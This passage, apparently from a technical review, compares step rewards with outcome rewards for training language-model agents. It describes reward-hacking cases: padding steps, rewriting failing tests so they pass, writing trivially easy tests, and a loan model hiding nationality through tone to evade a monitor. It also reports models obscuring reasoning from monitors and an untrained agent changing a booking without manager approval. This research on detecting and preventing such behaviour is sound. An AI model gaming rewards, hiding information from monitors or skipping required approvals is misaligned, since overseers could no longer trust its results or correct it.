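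Using the lowest step score as the measure encourages this shortcut, because an extra step can lower that score but never raise it. Agents can take a similar shortcut by stopping early or taking only safe actions. The minimum also gives no credit for repairs, so an agent that chooses black shoes by mistake and then corrects the colour still keeps the low score. Cheng and colleagues tested PURE only in mathematics, so neither problem has been measured in agents.

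Checking some final answers prevented the empty replies, but the answer checker also accepted long, repetitive solutions. The model began to write these in a run with doubled process rewards, and training collapsed within five updates.

### How models exploit step scores

Exploits often depend on how developers combine the step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested several combinations in mathematics and reports that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, both the reward and the number of steps rose throughout training. Padding easily raises an average. A solution with three good steps and one bad one averages 0.75, and adding six trivial but correct steps raises that to 0.9. With another combination, the model wrote everything as a single step. In a third case, the model failed the problem it was given and then appended a different problem with its solution, which the reward model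 gave full marks.

The easiest way for an agent to inflate its step reward is to make more tool calls. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 for each turn with a valid call and caps the total of these rewards at 1 to discourage meaningless calls. It adds 1 for success and subtracts 1 for failure, so a failed attempt with ten such turns scores 0 and a successful one with none scores 1. The cap keeps successes ahead of failures, but among failed attempts, those with more of these turns still score higher until they reach the cap.

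Penalising tool calls can push an agent to make too few. *ASTRA* (2026) compared three rewards for partly completed tasks, each calculated over a whole attempt. Precision is the number of subtasks solved per tool call, recall is the share of required subtasks solved, and F1 combines the two. Solving one of four subtasks with a single call gives a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. Solving all four with eight calls gives a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Agents trained on precision alone made fewer and fewer calls until training collapsed, while training with F1 remained stable.

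An agent can also take steps that only look like good work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a search tool but then guesses the answer from what it already knew. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored an agent's every reply to a simulated user, and the agent learned to put several questions in one reply and to present its questions as lists of options. Models trained on single replies had learned the same habits, so letting the reward model see the whole conversation didn't prevent them.

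*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains software agents with safeguards against steps performed only to earn reward. A language model helps judge whether each stage of the work met its goal. If the goal requires repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could appear to meet it by running the same test command several times. Fixed checks therefore look for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks can only take reward away, so the agent can't earn any by passing them.

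Wang and colleagues also limit the stage rewards. A step in a successful attempt receives 1.5 if its stage met the goal and 0.5 if it didn't, while a step in a failed attempt receives −0.8 or −1.2. Apart from steps that the fixed checks penalise, a step in a successful attempt always receives a higher reward than a step in a failed one.

This limit does little when every attempt fails, which is one of the cases where the stage rewards apply. Training subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if half of the steps in a stage earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2, their credits become +1 and −1. Success and failure earn the same credits when half the attempts in a group succeed. An agent that fools the judge on a hard task therefore gains as much credit as it would for succeeding in such a group.

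The best-documented collapses from exploitation come from mathematics, where researchers can easily compare PRM scores with right answers. Much of the published work on agents consists of examples and precautions, which don't show how often exploitation occurs. A rising reward also doesn't guarantee rising accuracy. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions one reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

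### Right answers and sound reasoning

Oversight is a reason to want step rewards, as well as faster learning. An outcome reward favours whatever produces a good result, including methods that nobody would approve of. If people reward only the steps they understand and accept, training should keep the model's methods understandable and acceptable.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The process-based version learned to imitate solutions written by people, while the outcome-based version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Some versions also used a reward model trained on either final answers or human labels for individual steps.

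Each system generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one. Human raters then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions from each system that had reached the right answer.

| Training | How it selects a solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
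| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained on outcomes reached right answers through faulty reasoning far more often. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out six masks per day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer of 12.

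The raters often disagreed, so the reasoning-error figures are rough. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters must find an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The ranges for the two majority-vote systems overlap.

Although the outcome reward model learned only from final answers, its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome-based system was trained against this reward model instead of the final answers.

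In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking answers indirectly checks the steps. This may not hold in other work, where bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting more satisfaction.

### Whether rollout labels check the process

The objection to using rollout labels for oversight is that they divide the outcome reward among the steps without checking how the agent reached the result.

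Suppose a coding agent earns its outcome reward when a project's tests pass, and it has a 0.3 chance of earning it. Repairing part of the bug raises the chance to 0.6. Rewriting the failing test so that it always passes raises it to 1 instead. Accurate rollout labels then give the repair +0.3 and the cheating +0.7. More rollouts wouldn't fix this, because they would only make the estimate for cheating more precise.

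The theorem on shaping leads to the same conclusion. If cheating is the best policy under the outcome reward, it remains the best policy after developers add rewards based on changes in value.

The objection applies to most of the cheap methods in earlier sections. TD learning, shared states and implicit rewards derive step credit from outcomes, and IGPO derives it from the correct answer. Human correctness labels and the written rubric in *PRO-Step* check the process, at least as far as the labeller can follow it. DM-PRM falls in between because its judge sees whether the attempt succeeded before scoring the steps.

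The form of a label doesn't show whether it supervises the process. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who scores a step may be judging the step itself or deferring to what happened afterwards. Zhang similarly warns against using one number called "credit" for both how plausible a step looks and how well it predicts success.

Rollout labels still have some value for oversight, because they can expose the lucky successes described earlier.

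### MONA: approving actions without seeing the results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that starts from this objection. They study multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later reward that the agent doesn't deserve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

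ordinary training maximises: reward for this action + later rewards

MONA maximises: reward for this action + approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, which may be a person or a model, must not base the estimate on what happened next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

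MONA therefore gives up the property that Ng and colleagues proved, because approval is meant to change the best policy whenever the outcome reward favours something the overseer wouldn't endorse.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first two, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, both kinds had the same step rewards.

In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming task, and another model scored whether they were valid and correct. The first model then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. For a function that detects prime numbers, it could test only 4, 6, 8 and 9, and code that always answers "no" would pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. A model trained with MONA did better on those tests despite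 earning a lower measured reward.

In a loan-review task, the model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without that information, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

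In a small grid world, a camera ended the task once the agent had pushed a box into a hole. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but at least one planning horizon still allowed this without reward hacking.

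Another loan experiment tested the objection to rollout labels. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision on each rewritten application, and the result of this rollout became the rewrite's approval score. Although training was still myopic, the rewriting model again hid information about nationality, this time in a tone it had learned the frozen model would pick up. This is the strongest evidence here that rollout labels can undo the oversight that step rewards might provide, but the task had only two steps.

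### What approval costs

MONA avoids the computation that rollouts require, but an overseer must judge every action without considering its results. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to do this. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive one predicts whether the action will help the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole attempt and scores each action by the attempt's final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

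The agent also gives up effective strategies when the overseer can't see why they work. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance.

It also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Developers have to divide the work into steps small enough to check. Even then, the agent has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

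Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss in performance. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold. The experiments provide little evidence about long tasks, since both language-model settings had two steps.

### Training pressure on visible reasoning

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and people or monitoring software can read it for signs of trouble. If a step reward also scores this text, the agent can increase its reward either by reasoning better or by writing reasoning that scores well while choosing its actions on other grounds. Uesato and colleagues note that written reasoning need not match what happens inside the model. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes step-by-step supervision as potentially harder to game, but warns that models may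 learn to obscure their reasoning from monitors.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training an agent against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training removes only the bad behaviour that the monitor can detect. They imagine an agent that tries to make money by sending malware. If developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner finds the malware, it may learn to compress the malware so that the scanner misses it.

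Their loan experiment supports only part of this account. The model hid information from the monitor, but the monitor may not have caused this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject. The reward for correct decisions was enough to teach the hidden signal, so leaving the reasoning unscored would not have prevented it.

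The DeepMind researchers advise developers who use a monitor's score as a training reward not to let later rewards influence earlier steps, unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. For early 2025 systems, they recommend that developers try more monitoring for reward hacking before resorting to MONA.

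## When step supervision is worth its price

Developers may want step rewards for oversight even if training becomes slower. If they want only faster learning, they have to compare step rewards with the simpler option of using the same compute to run additional complete attempts and score the outcomes.

### Another attempt or better credit

Suppose that a training update with step rewards takes c times as much compute as an update without them, and achieves as much as s of those updates. Step rewards save compute only if s is greater than c.

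For rollout labels, c depends heavily on how many steps developers label. Four rollouts after every step of a 50-step attempt take 5,100 actions, so c is about 103. Four rollouts from each of five evenly spaced points take as many actions as ten full attempts, however long the task is, so c is 11. For a judge that needs little compute, such as DM-PRM's decision model, c is barely above 1.

Step supervision takes even longer in slow environments. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents on a local collection of documents instead of the live web, which cut the waiting time per rollout from 186 seconds to 0.8. Labelling one 50-step attempt with five candidates per step and five rollouts per candidate takes 1,250 rollouts. If each rollout waits half as long as a full attempt on average, the waiting time adds up to about 32 hours with the live web, or 8 minutes with the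 local collection. But the local collection also speeds up full attempts, so it isn't by itself a reason to choose rollout labels over more attempts.

The usefulness, s, depends on how much the agent can already learn from outcomes. GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures. The table shows the average number of attempts needed to get one such group of eight.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both results | Attempts per useful group |
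|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

Labelling that 50-step attempt takes as much compute as running 637 plain attempts. These would contain about 45 useful groups at a 10% success rate and about six at 1%, but probably none at 0.1%. Outcome rewards are therefore hard to beat when the agent succeeds fairly often.

Errors in the step labels lower s, and errors that favour the wrong actions can make s negative. In DM-PRM's WebShop pilot, for example, training on the step scores made the agent buy less.

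### One method at equal updates, time and tokens

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured both sides of this comparison in mathematics. They cut each solution at five points and sampled up to four continuations from each point. A segment's credit was the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer. They added this credit to the usual GRPO credit and compared the result with outcome-only GRPO.

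In the main experiment, each method could generate 12.25 million tokens while training Qwen2.5-1.5B. With four continuations per point, the continuations used 91% of the tokens, as a c of 11 implies. The model received only 50 updates with this method, compared with 584 when trained on outcomes alone.

After the same number of updates, the model with step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the model without them. The table shows the average difference across twelve pairs of training runs when both methods had the same resources.

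| Continuations per point | Equal training time | Equal generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −6.8 |
| 2 | −5.1 | −11.2 |
| 4 | −7.8 | −14.9 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because the model generates the continuations but doesn't train on them, and GPUs can generate text quickly in large batches.

Singh and colleagues also estimated s from how well an update pointed towards higher accuracy. At the start of training, the reward with four continuations made an update 1.56 times as useful, but the update would have needed to be nearly 12 times as useful (584/50) to break even on tokens.

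More accurate labels would not have closed this gap. Randomness in the continuations contributed only 4% of the average squared size of an update, so the extra continuations mostly added compute.

Step estimates that required less compute came closer to being worthwhile. One version replaced the continuations with a small model that predicts success from the policy's internal activations. It generated no extra tokens and finished 0.7 points ahead of training on outcomes alone at equal tokens. But fitting the predictor added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time this version finished 0.7 points behind.

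Selecting which problems to train on was a more reliable use of compute. For each update, Singh and colleagues predicted the model's chance of success on 24 problems, then trained on the six with predictions nearest 50% and two chosen at random. With equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B. With equal time, the gains were 0.5 and 1.0 points. The method helped in four of the five settings where the model was likely to fail on most of the 24 problems, and in none of the other seven. When most problems are too hard, choosing those near 50% gives the model easier ones.

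These experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and solutions of at most 768 tokens, so they don't establish whether step supervision is worthwhile for agents. Labeling every step with rollouts takes more compute on longer tasks, but better credit assignment could also help more there. ProVer, which runs rollouts around only one short segment, beat GRPO even when GRPO had the same number of extra attempts. Rollouts can therefore be worth the compute if developers run few of them and choose the steps well.

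### Training on outcomes alone

DeepSeek made the best-known decision against PRMs. Its January 2025 report on R1 lists them among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. They also expected a learned PRM to lead to reward hacking, and they expected retraining it to take more resources and complicate the process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search. Zhang cites R1 as evidence that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward can produce long chains of reasoning.

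That account is now mainly of historical interest and concerns reasoning within a single reply, but some developers still avoid learned rewards for similar reasons. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its developers chose such tasks to avoid training a reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. They were rejecting learned reward models in general, and one report can't show what most developers do.

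Microsoft's ThinkingBox provides more direct evidence about agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 test tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records with tools. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The agent passes only if it made every required change and no others. For 30 tasks, its final message must also meet set conditions.

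Li and colleagues used the same all-or-nothing check as the only reward for training Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO. The run took 50 updates on 24 H100 GPUs, with 18 groups of eight attempts per update, or about 7,200 attempts in total. The results below come from 20 attempts at each test task. The last two rows are from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of Microsoft's results.

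| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, a change that requires a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The trained model never did, and it left every record correct in 19 attempts. A single score at the end was enough to teach it to avoid the forbidden step, because that step left a trace in the database.

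Training mostly made the agent more consistent on tasks it already solved some of the time. The number of tasks it never solved rose from 54 to 61.

The recipe also depended on choosing suitable tasks. Li and colleagues first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and dropped those with an estimated success rate below 8% or above 90%, which left 187 tasks. At a success rate of 8%, about half of all groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. During training, the team also replaced groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

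The experiment shows that outcome rewards alone can produce a large gain, but it has no version with step rewards, so it doesn't show whether they would have added anything. Its training tasks are also not public. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's blog post calls the test tasks out-of-distribution, while according to the notes published with the code, they come from the same kinds of workflow as the training tasks. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

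### When every attempt fails

Outcome rewards depend on early successes, as a weaker model in the same study shows. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, which solved only 5.7% of the test tasks before training and 13.3% afterwards.

| Kind of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 19.9% | 41.9% |
| Hotel booking | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Consulting support | 2.3% | 3.4% |
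| Bank support | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Car insurance | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The largest gains came where the model already succeeded most often. This may be partly because the training set excluded tasks the model nearly always failed, so it probably contained few from the three weakest areas. But including those tasks would mostly have added groups of failed attempts, which are useless for training.

Rollout labels don't solve this problem, because they also depend on outcomes. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1% from every point in a failed 50-step attempt, and labelling it takes 1,250 rollouts, five for each of 250 actions. There is a 29% chance that no rollout would succeed and every action would score zero. If one rollout succeeded, one action would score 0.2 through luck and the rest would score zero.

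Restarting helps if the developers have a successful trajectory, such as an expert's. An agent that can't complete a 50-step task may manage the last five, so rollouts from late in the expert's trajectory contain both successes and failures. IPR starts from expert trajectories for its comparisons, although Xiong and colleagues did not design it for this case.

Step scores that don't depend on the agent's own successes can help from the first attempt. DM-PRM gets such scores from a judge, and IGPO and TRACE get them from the known answer. In both cases s can be very large, because the update without step rewards achieves nothing.

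Developers can also change the task so that some attempts succeed. They can start with easier versions of the task, train the agent on demonstrations first, or give partial credit for incomplete work. These changes are often cheaper than labelling steps, but partial credit needs the same care as a step reward.

### What outcome labels can reveal about steps

Outcome labels contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares a learner that receives only the total reward for each attempt with one that receives the true reward for every step. It proves that, with suitable data, the guarantees for learning from total rewards are worse only by factors polynomial in the number of steps.

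Their method reconstructs the step rewards from the totals. It assumes that each total is the sum of hidden step rewards, then chooses the reward model r that minimises

sum over attempts of (r added up over the attempt's steps − recorded total)².

An algorithm that requires step rewards can then use the reconstructed ones.

A model could in principle get every total right by overrating one step and underrating another. Suppose that two search queries lead to the same page of results, where the agent opens one of two items, and that the data contain three attempts:

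| Query | Item | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first two rows show that item 1 is worth 0.25 more than item 2. The first and third show that query 1 is worth 0.25 more than query 2. Query 2 followed by item 2 should therefore earn 0.5, although no attempt included that combination. The totals don't show how the reward divides between the query and the item, but shifting a constant amount from one to the other doesn't change which choices are best.

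Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's predicted average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts and M is the number of candidate reward models. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the policy takes that action in that situation and how often the data do.

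Suppose the data contain the better of two actions half the time at each of 50 steps, while a good policy always takes it. If the agent's earlier actions don't affect which situations come up, C is 2. Comparing whole trajectories instead would give a ratio of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, because the data would almost never contain the better action at all 50 steps. The proof's main achievement is to replace this trajectory ratio with C.

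Under the bound, keeping the error constant requires the number of attempts, n, to grow with the cube of the number of steps, H. A task with ten times as many steps could therefore need up to a thousand times as many attempts, though the real increase may be much smaller.

The coverage condition fits language model agents poorly. If the situation includes everything the agent has read and written, two attempts never share a situation after they first differ, and C can also rise to 2⁵⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models when each token extends the state. A learner with true step rewards has the same coverage problem, so the comparison still holds, but it guarantees little for either learner.

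The theorem also assumes that the attempts already exist, so it doesn't cover exploration, the work of finding actions that succeed. If the data never contain an action that a good policy needs, C is infinite. This happens when every attempt fails because the agent never tries the right action.

The theorem also leaves out compute, since it counts attempts but not the tokens they use or the work of searching for the best reward model. It compares outcome labels with exact step rewards, whereas developers have to pay for step labels that contain errors. The result is a good reason to doubt that agents need step labels in principle, but it doesn't show which kind of training is cheaper.

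Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards from rollouts. They proved that the exact advantages of any policy μ can serve as the step rewards without changing which policy is best. The average total of these rewards for a policy π equals

π's average outcome reward − μ's average outcome reward,

and the second term is the same for every π. Using the value Q instead can lead to a worse policy. This supports using a separate prover, as Setlur and colleagues do, although it leaves open which prover makes learning fastest.

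### Three kinds of reward in one study

If developers decide to buy a PRM, they still have to choose how much to spend on it. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared three ways of scoring an agent's work, all with the now old LLaMA-3-8B:

- The tree-search reward model learned from average outcomes in trees of rollouts.
- The implicit reward model learned from the outcomes of 16 complete attempts per task, with no step labels.
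- The judge was the language model itself, which received instructions but no training.

The reward models were trained on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The agent then made five attempts at each test task, and each method picked one of the five. The first column of results is a weighted average over nine sets of tasks, six of which were new to the reward models. It uses an agent that had no extra training, while the other columns use an agent trained on demonstrations.

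| Method | Nine sets | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Tree-search reward model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |

The scores rise with the cost of building the reward. On ALFWorld, however, the implicit model, which used no step labels, did as well as the tree-search model, so the search did not improve results there. The judge's poor results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

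The comparison gave the tree-search model many more rollouts, and Xia and colleagues did not test whether the implicit model would catch up if given as many. All three methods also chose between finished attempts, so the table is weak evidence of how well they score single steps.

A separate test used the tree-search model to guide the agent at every step, with 25 candidate actions per step. The average score over the nine sets rose from 61.5 to 63.3, although scores fell on four of them. The agent also had to try about five times as many actions as in five separate attempts. With the trained agent, the gains were larger on WebShop (from 71.0 to 75.3) and SciWorld (from 76.1 to 82.6).

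An expensive PRM can be worthwhile if several agents use it. The tree-search PRM was trained on attempts by an 8B agent but also raised a 70B agent's average score by 12.6 points. Developers can label the data once and use the PRM with several agents, whereas Singh and colleagues' rollouts scored solutions for a single update. The saving lasts only while the PRM stays accurate, and in reinforcement learning Choudhury had to retrain his PRM as the agent changed.

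### How to read claims of savings

A method can look efficient because its developers counted only some of the resources it uses, as with AgentPRM's eightfold figure and RRO's sample counts. The choice of what to count can even reverse a result, as when Singh and colleagues found the same step reward 1.5 points ahead at equal updates but 14.9 points behind at equal tokens.

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment, checking whether each one gave competing methods equal budgets, reported the extra cost of its own method, removed parts of the method to test their effect, measured uncertainty and explained how it restarted tasks. Zhang did not choose the papers at random, so the audit can't show how common each practice is in the field. It also doesn't rank the methods, because their experiments differ too much.

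When gains are small, repeated runs matter as much as equal budgets. Singh and colleagues needed 60 pairs of runs to estimate the 0.8-point gain from choosing problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.1. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the difference between paired runs, so with only three pairs it would extend about 3.4 points on either side of the estimate. Many papers on agents report a single run or an average of three. Their gains of ten points are probably real, but a gain of two points could easily disappear with more runs.

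Developers should also try raising the baseline's learning rate before adding labels or rollouts. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as choosing the problems did, and required no extra labels or rollouts.
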